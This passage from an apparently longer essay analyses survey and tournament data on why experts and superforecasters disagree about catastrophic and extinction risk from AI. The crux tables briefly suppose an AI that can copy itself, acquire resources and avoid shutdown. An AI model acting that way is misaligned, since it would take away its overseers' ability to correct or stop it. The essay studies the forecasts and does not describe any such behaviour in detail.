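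Hadshar, who co-wrote an account of the AI forecasts with the institute, reports these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
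| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent, so the experts' figure went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. When the deadline for extinction moved to 2200, the medians were 3 and 7 per cent, and the experts' figure was little more than twice as high. Much of the dispute seems to be about how soon a disaster would follow AGI, though only 23 AI experts answered these questions.

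Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians. The reason is a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that two rational people with identical priors must have equal current probabilities if each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors "problematic". It is hard to see why a nuclear specialist, a machine-learning researcher and a superforecaster would share priors, so lasting disagreement between them does not prove bias.

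Karger and his co-authors nevertheless suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about a future so distant that they would never be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

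The extreme forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased person who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s would also give a low risk for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The overestimates are stronger evidence, but they could come from spending time mostly with other worried people, or from the common habit of assuming that others think as we do. Neither requires loyalty to a group, and neither does searching for confirmation.

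Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, a group of only five people, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for all AI experts. According to Hadshar, superforecasters did better than experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

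Although the superforecasters were sceptical about extinction, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks. If superforecasters doubted AI risk to show that they belonged to the group, one would expect them to be less willing to spend money on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* shows that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions, so their record does not settle which group is right.

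### Eleven against eleven

Critics of the tournament suspected that the participants had not engaged with each other properly. Many superforecasters might have been new to the arguments about AI, and the blogger Scott Alexander wondered whether some of the AI experts were "people who make robot arms". *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller adversarial collaboration they ran in April and May 2023 to address these objections. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

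Each side of the debate had eleven people. All the sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the tournament, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Many of them came through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or through the effective altruism community.

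For eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where they tried to summarise each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read essays on why AI might be dangerous and questioned experts from DeepMind and other organisations. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of people would not count, although many people would call it one.

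| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The medians exaggerate how much the two sides persuaded each other. Five sceptics raised their estimates in response to the project or to events, but four lowered theirs, and the group's mean fell. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60 to 30 per cent partly for this reason.

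These three changed their minds because of events, which is weak evidence against identity-protective cognition, since someone protecting an identity built on fear of AI would be expected to resist reassuring news. But the reassuring news was that other people had started to share their fear, so it was probably easy to accept.

Failing to persuade an opponent is also normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent reported that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and about 41 per cent gave complicated answers, such as that each theory had evolved a bit.

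### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the two sides had not understood each other. To test this, they asked participants to list the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human would be hard and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants worried about fast progress, the difficulty of controlling AI and the commercial pressure to take risks.

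One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' lists omitted the concerned group's argument that human survival would also require many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

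Even so, misunderstanding can hardly explain estimates that differ more than a hundredfold. The summaries are weaker evidence against identity protection, because a person can know a claim well enough to repeat it and still reject it, as in Kahan's example about evolution. They do make it less likely that participants protected their beliefs simply by refusing to listen.

### The search for a crux

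The two sides might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should be able to name events that would bring their views closer together. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for such cruxes, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each participant's estimate of that risk must be if the event did not happen.

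They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Uncertainty about an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This is zero when the person is certain and highest at 50 per cent. If c is the chance of the crux event, p₁ the risk of catastrophe if it happens and p₀ the risk if it does not, then

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)].

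Suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 an AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If so, she would raise her estimate of the risk to 28 per cent. If not, she would have to lower it to 15.7 per cent, because the weighted average of the two must be 20. Her uncertainty about catastrophe, measured as entropy with base-10 logarithms, is now 0.2173, and she expects it to be 0.2128 once she learns the answer. She should therefore expect the answer to remove about 2 per cent of her uncertainty.

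By this measure, the best questions for the concerned group as a whole were about as informative as this one. The table gives median answers to some of the more interesting questions. The concerned group started at a median of 25 per cent and the sceptics at 0.10 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptical: chance | Sceptical: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
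| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to controlling AI | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their P(doom) | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster's chance of extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

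The first of these questions was the best at bringing the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues worked out its effect on every pair of opponents and used the middle pair as their example. The sceptic in that pair put the risk at 0.2 per cent and the concerned participant at 22.9, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic would hardly move. If they did not, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining the pair's odds gives a 22.2 per cent chance that evaluators find them, so the expected gap is

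0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

The gap between the two participants is about one point smaller than before, or 5.35 per cent smaller on the logarithmic scale Rosenberg and colleagues use to measure disagreement. The two would probably end up closer only because nothing alarming happened and the concerned participant became less worried.

The effect would be fairly small even if nobody were stubborn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising it to 1 per cent, because a one-in-ten chance of a 1 per cent estimate already accounts for the full 0.1 per cent. The effect is also limited because the years to 2030 are a small part of the period to 2100.

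A much better crux could have existed. Two people might, for example, put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 and 40 per cent. Both might think extinction is 90 per cent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it does not, but the first puts the chance of such growth at 1 per cent and the second at 44. Once they knew in 2030 whether it had happened, they would agree almost completely. The participants found no question close to this, so different expectations about the next few years explain little of their disagreement.

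The two groups disagreed sharply about longer-term economic growth. The concerned group's median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070 was 43 per cent, and the sceptics' was 2 per cent. Every concerned participant gave a higher estimate than any sceptic. But participants disagreed even within their own groups about how such growth would affect the likelihood of catastrophe. Six concerned participants thought it would make catastrophe less likely, for example because it would show that people could control powerful AI, and the other five thought the opposite. Among the sceptics, five thought catastrophe would become more likely, two thought it would become less likely, and four expected no difference. If each group had simply adopted a package of opinions, one would expect more agreement within it.

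All these conditional estimates are fragile. The concerned group estimated the risk if AI caused two disasters with rising death tolls by 2030. Their median was 37 per cent when participants spent ten minutes on the question and 17 per cent when they spent about an hour. They also expected new AI policies to change their estimates little, but several lowered them substantially when politicians began to pay attention.

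### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides came much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or reduce average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives separate medians for each period, so the columns do not add up to 100.

| First such outcome | Concerned | Sceptical |
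|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The median forecast of a bad outcome over the whole thousand years was about 40 per cent in the concerned group and 30 per cent among the sceptics. The groups agreed less than these medians suggest, because at least three-quarters of the concerned group were more pessimistic than the median sceptic. The agreement also depends on counting harms much milder than extinction. The median forecast that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was still 12 per cent in the concerned group and 0.02 per cent among the sceptics.

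Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant areas, and the concerned group gave 88 per cent. Disagreement about whether such AI will arrive by 2100 therefore cannot explain the gap in their risk estimates for that date. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve slowly and that companies or governments might choose not to use the technology widely. They expected that around 2450 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the concerned group expected this around 2045.

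This weakens the idea of a single belief cluster in which people who expect AGI also fear it. But the organisers picked participants for their views on risk, so these 22 people cannot show how common any combination of beliefs is among AI researchers.

### Base rates and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreements that went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before). They argued that humanity has survived for a very long time and that new technology usually takes years to spread. The concerned group thought such comparisons were of little use for something as new as AI, and pointed instead to the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

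Both sides also argued that a long chain of events is unlikely, but they disagreed about which outcome needs the chain. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30 per cent chance if the previous ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24 per cent.

Now suppose survival requires five things to go right, each with a 90 per cent chance. The chance of survival is

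0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59 per cent,

which leaves a 41 per cent chance of extinction. None of the individual probabilities looks extreme, but the second risk is about 170 times the first. The gap between the two groups' final medians was about as large.

A disagreement about method could explain the lack of convergence even if group loyalty played no part. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour first. Participants could exchange arguments for weeks without producing anything the other side counted as strong evidence.

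It is unclear how general these habits are. One reader of the institute's summary asked whether the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on most subjects or only on AI. If they do so only on AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. The same question applies to the sceptics' preference for base rates. An organiser could give both groups an unfamiliar problem on which past cases point to disaster and a theoretical argument points to safety, and see whether each group keeps to its usual method.

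### When peers change their minds

Each side's most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which is the result that looks most like group identity. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five prominent safety researchers would halve their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe.

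These questions mattered much less to the sceptics. News about the safety researchers would make no difference to the median sceptic. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The question would be expected to widen the gap between the two groups, because the concerned group would become more worried if the safety researchers did not halve their estimates, while most sceptics would not change their views.

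The groups had also come through different networks, as one would expect if people take their opinions from their friends. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, while the concerned participants came largely through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community.

But a peer's change of mind can also be ordinary evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that reassuring evidence about AI will appear by 2030. If it does, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent, and if it does not, at 30. Her current estimate is therefore

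0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 25 per cent.

She thinks the safety researchers she trusts are 90 per cent likely to halve their estimates if the evidence appears and only 5 per cent likely to do so otherwise. If she learns only that they have halved them, the chance that the evidence exists is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82.

Her own estimate of the risk then falls to about 9.5 per cent. She has treated her colleagues' reactions as a sign of whether the evidence exists, without deferring to their judgement. If she thinks another group is equally likely to change its mind whether or not the evidence exists, its change of mind gives her no reason to move from 25 per cent.

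Rosenberg and colleagues think this is the more likely explanation, but they did not test it. It also does not explain why people trust one group's judgement over another's. Kahan's experiments show that whether people accept someone as an expert can depend on whether they welcome that person's conclusion.

The questions account for some of the difference between the groups. The superforecasters' median would have to rise more than tenfold, from about 0.4 to 5 per cent, while the safety researchers would only have to halve theirs. A sceptic who thinks these researchers are far too worried has little reason to react if one of them lowers an estimate from 20 to 10 per cent.

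A better question could separate evidence from social pressure by asking participants to imagine that they have read all the new evidence themselves, and then say whether their colleagues' opinions would still matter. Those opinions would not matter to the researcher in the example, because she would already know whether the reassuring evidence exists. Someone worried about losing friends would still feel pressure to agree with their colleagues. The test would not be perfect, since participants might also defer to colleagues who understand the evidence better.

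### An audience that did move

Unlike these long debates, the Harvard event mentioned earlier, in March 2026, changed many people's estimates in about an hour. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

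Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges, and a small shift could move the median to the next range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

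People who had heard least about the subject moved most.

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

This makes it less surprising that the long debates did little to change participants' views. A good argument should have the most effect the first time a person hears it, and most of the participants in the 2023 project had already taken part in the tournament or worked on AI risk.

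The Harvard result is still poor evidence about how sceptics would respond, because the self-selected audience was already so worried. The survey also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Although answers were anonymous, some respondents may have given higher figures because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who wanted them to do so.

The event had no comparison group, unlike Field's small experiment with warnings about AI. A second event with a sceptical speaker and a similar audience would show whether newcomers were responding to the case for danger in particular or to whichever case they had just heard.

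## Forecasts tracked over time and checked against events

Debates about AI risk show how people respond to arguments, but most of the claims in them are about the future and can't be checked yet. By 2026, some forecasts about AI could be checked, and one large panel had answered the same question twice, so it was also possible to see how people respond to events.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

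The panel, known as LEAP, is a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the panel's first three rounds, or waves. The panel's 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

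About once a month, the experts answer five or six questions and explain their reasons in writing, which takes about 45 minutes. The Institute pays them up to $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy. Most questions have rules, set in advance, for what will count as the answer. For a quantity such as a test score, panellists give a low, a middle and a high forecast. They think the result has a 25 per cent chance of falling below the low forecast and a 25 per cent chance of exceeding the high one. The width of this range shows how unsure each panellist is, not how much the panellists disagree.

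Some questions have no objective answer, so LEAP asks panellists to predict what the panel itself will think later. This led to a mistake. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning AI that can match or surpass the best people in most fields. As the forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out, the experts had in fact predicted what share of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 70 per cent likely. She expects 60 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5 per cent to choose it if it does not. Her forecast of the vote is then

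0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 5 = 43.5 per cent.

The LEAP team changed the wording and maintained that its main findings still held. The difference matters to anyone studying group identity, because a respondent's answer mixes her own view of AI with her opinion of her colleagues.

About 28 per cent of participants had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14 per cent of those invited, under a broad definition that included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18 per cent of those invited but only 8 per cent of participants. When Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct both imbalances, the panel's forecasts hardly changed.

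If people with ties to effective altruism had made very different forecasts from everyone else, halving their influence should have changed the median more. But the same correction gave more weight to laboratory staff, who may also expect fast progress, so the two changes could have cancelled out. A median also moves little when a minority with extreme views is given less weight.

### Professions that forecast alike

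Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of expert, pair by pair, on 68 forecasts of how far AI would progress or spread. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8 per cent) were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The panel gives little support to the stereotypes that economists doubt fast progress and AI company staff expect it.

The groups were fairly small, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, so the study could have missed real differences. By a rough calculation, a comparison between two groups of 76 people would give a significant result nearly a quarter of the time if the true gap were 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out answers are). If gaps of that size were common, far more than 7.8 per cent of the comparisons would have been significant, so the professions probably differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations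 on most questions.

This is the best evidence against the idea that AI experts take their forecasts from their profession. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the questions were about topics such as test scores, investment and self-driving taxis. Identity protection should have the least effect on technical questions like these. In Field's survey, professions differed most clearly about danger.

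Agreement between professions also does not rule out clusters that cut across them. Suppose half the people in every profession expect AI to solve 20 per cent of a set of problems and the other half expect 80 per cent. Every profession then has an average of 50 per cent, so comparing the averages would not reveal the split.

Individual panellists did disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues divided the total variation in forecasts into two parts by a standard rule:

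total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts.

Across the questions that allowed this calculation, individual experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49 per cent of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51 per cent. For example, a quarter of the experts gave at most a 30 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. Another quarter gave at least an 81 per cent chance.

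The 51 per cent figure could arise with or without clusters. People could disagree just as much if those who expected fast progress in mathematics were no more likely than others to expect it in medicine or transport. To find clusters, researchers have to check whether the same people give high answers on many questions. Murphy and colleagues planned to do this by searching the forecasts for "schools of thought". The Institute's reports on its spring 2026 waves still compare experts with superforecasters and the public, and do not group panellists by how they answered across questions.

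The superforecasters' answers hint that such patterns may be loose. They leaned towards caution, predicting less progress than the experts in 26 per cent of forecasts and more in 4 per cent. Their median forecast was that self-driving taxis would provide 8 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, against the experts' 20 per cent. But they expected drugs discovered with AI to earn 45 per cent of sales from newly approved drugs in 2040, against the experts' 25 per cent.

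### Nine months later

In summer 2025, LEAP asked its panel how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale that compares AI with earlier technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is an event comparable to the rise of humans. The panel answered again in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

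| | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters, the more sceptical group, moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. This conflicts with identity-protective cognition, because people who protect a sceptical identity should resist evidence of AI's importance. The comparison is limited, since the question is about AI's impact in general and somebody can move from level 8 to level 9 because they expect AI to cure diseases.

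Individual answers also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. About 74 per cent of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15 per cent rose by more than one and 11 per cent fell by more than one. The falls are surprising because they came during nine months of rapid progress. Some people may have had good reasons to be less impressed, such as slow adoption by businesses, but others may have answered a vague question differently the second time. Repeated surveys of one panel can help separate real changes of mind from noise, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests, but two rounds are barely enough. A third would help because people who had answered carelessly would be more likely to drift back towards their first answer than people who had really changed their minds.

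Superforecasters have also lost much of their reputation for forecasting late dates. In the same wave, their median forecast for AGI was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. These medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80 per cent likely. AGI was defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on most of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

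### Catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid

Between May and June 2026, LEAP asked its panellists how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered once assuming that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and again assuming that it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answer under each assumption.

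| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists both attributed the difference to fast progress leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would provoke protective measures before one killed so many people. So people can accept at least one link between early AGI and catastrophe without belonging to a worried community.

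The table also limits how much of the dispute about catastrophe can come from disagreement about progress. If two people accept these medians, but one is certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, their estimates for 2100 will differ by a factor of five. In the 2023 debate, the concerned and sceptical groups' final medians differed by a factor of more than 150. The two figures concern different events, and existential catastrophe is much less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. Even so, a fivefold difference is far too small to explain the gap between the groups, which must come mainly from beliefs about what happens once AI is very capable.

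The experts' figures are no higher than those from before ChatGPT. About 30 AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 12 per cent for a catastrophe of the same size by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's experts gave 10 per cent even when they assumed it. The comparison suggests that the choice of experts can affect the forecast as much as four years of progress. It does not show that anyone became less worried, because LEAP's experts are different people, many of them economists or policy specialists.

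Superforecasters were more worried than experts about a lesser harm. They gave a median 70 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 per cent for the experts and 35 per cent for the public. If the superforecasters' doubts about extinction came from a general loyalty to scepticism about AI, we would expect lower figures here too. They apparently think AI could cause serious harm far short of extinction.

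### Separating progress from its effects

Economists disagree about how AI will affect growth, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses a method for studying their forecasts that researchers could also apply to catastrophic risk. Economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also forecast economic growth and other outcomes, first with no assumption about AI and then assuming each scenario in turn.

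If a person's answers are consistent, the overall growth forecast is

chance of slow × growth if slow + chance of moderate × growth if moderate + chance of rapid × growth if rapid.

Two economists' forecasts can differ because they disagree about how much AI will progress or about what effects that progress will have. An economist who thinks robots and regulation will hold back growth may forecast 2.5 per cent a year even if AI can do almost anything. A variance decomposition estimates how much of the disagreement comes from each source.

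Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mostly because they held different beliefs about the effects of very capable AI, and less because they held different beliefs about how quickly it would arrive. This contradicts the common view that economists doubt AI will transform the economy because they don't believe the technology will get very good. Differences between the groups were again small compared with differences within them.

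The same calculation for catastrophe would show how much of the belief cluster comes from multiplying probabilities. For example, four forecasters might all put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent if progress is not rapid.

| Chance of rapid progress | Risk if progress is rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.9% |
| 60% | 2% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 30% | 18.4% |

In a standard analysis, beliefs about progress account for 28 per cent of the variance in overall risk, and beliefs about danger account for 48 per cent. The other 24 per cent comes from the combination of the two, since the danger of rapid progress matters more to someone who expects it.

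If beliefs about progress explained most of the disagreement about catastrophe among real researchers, the dispute would be largely technical, and the next few years could settle much of it. Success or failure in building better models would resolve little of it if most of the disagreement came from beliefs about danger instead.

The calculation would also show any correlation between the first two columns. The four imaginary forecasters were designed to have none, and multiplication could not explain one. LEAP has most of the data for this test because it asked the same panel when rapid progress would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The published medians are not enough, because the test requires each person's pair of answers.

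### How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

The 2022 tournament included both short-term questions and questions about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose deadlines have passed. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and in an international mathematics competition.

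| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four depended on the same fast improvement in language models, so anyone who underestimated it was likely to be wrong on all four. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view by less than 4 to 1, and the other three add only a little.

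Experts in climate technology made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The superforecasters seem to have been cautious about new technology generally, which helped their forecasts on climate but hurt them on AI. This caution explains their errors better than a dislike of claims about AI does, though half a dozen questions are too few to prove it.

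Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended recent trends or one that assumed no change.

The forecasters with the best records disagreed about extinction. Agreement among them would have been a reason to give their estimates more weight. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so accurate forecasters were about as likely to be worried as inaccurate ones.

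This was a weak test of AI forecasting because most of the 38 questions concerned other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Someone who understood AI very well could still have scored poorly on hydrogen. Several questions more directly about AI will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written at length about the dangers of advanced AI, will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

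### Mathematics in 2026

LEAP's panellists made their first forecasts about mathematics in 2025, using FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems written by expert mathematicians. At the time, the best model had solved 19 per cent of the benchmark's first three tiers. The experts' median forecasts for those tiers were 31 per cent by the end of 2025, 55 per cent by the end of 2027 and 75 per cent by the end of 2030. The public expected 50 per cent by 2030.

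In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, a later and much harder set of problems (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). A model that solves nearly every Tier 4 problem would almost certainly score far above 75 per cent on the easier tiers, so the panel's median forecast for the end of 2030 was about four years too late. Only 23 per cent of the experts had expected a score of at least 90 per cent on the easier tiers by 2030.

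The forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems were even further off. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve one or substantially help solve one by the end of 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six unsolved problems, arrived in November 2026. A quarter of the experts had put the chance for the end of 2027 at 3 per cent or less, and only about a tenth had put it at 44.5 per cent or more.

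Some of the low forecasts were less mistaken than they look. The question counts a solution only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, reports it and most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that AI made an original, important contribution that would probably have been impossible without it. Several forecasters gave low figures because the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Someone who wrote "3 per cent" for this reason may have had no doubts about AI.

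Other forecasters doubted that language models would solve the problems, and wrote down why. They thought that these models recombine patterns from their training data, that the problems need new concepts, and that researchers would first have to invent different kinds of system. Those who gave high figures often thought that improved versions of existing models would be enough. This is the dispute about scaling, and the results of 2026 favour those who gave high figures. A sceptic can still reply that the newest models contain ideas that the models of 2025 lacked. That may be true, but the reply would be more convincing from someone who had named the missing ideas beforehand.

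Panellists also differed in how much they trusted Google DeepMind. In January 2025, its head had said that the company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Many panellists with high forecasts treated this as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as a corporate announcement. In Freeborn's simulation, people likewise drew different conclusions from one report because they disagreed about the source. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show that either group was right about the company.

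Experts, superforecasters and the public have continued to underestimate AI progress. In April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability took a human expert 1.5 hours, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Because the three groups have such different backgrounds, the most likely cause of their error is something they have in common, such as a habit of expecting trends to slow down.

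### Who changed their dates

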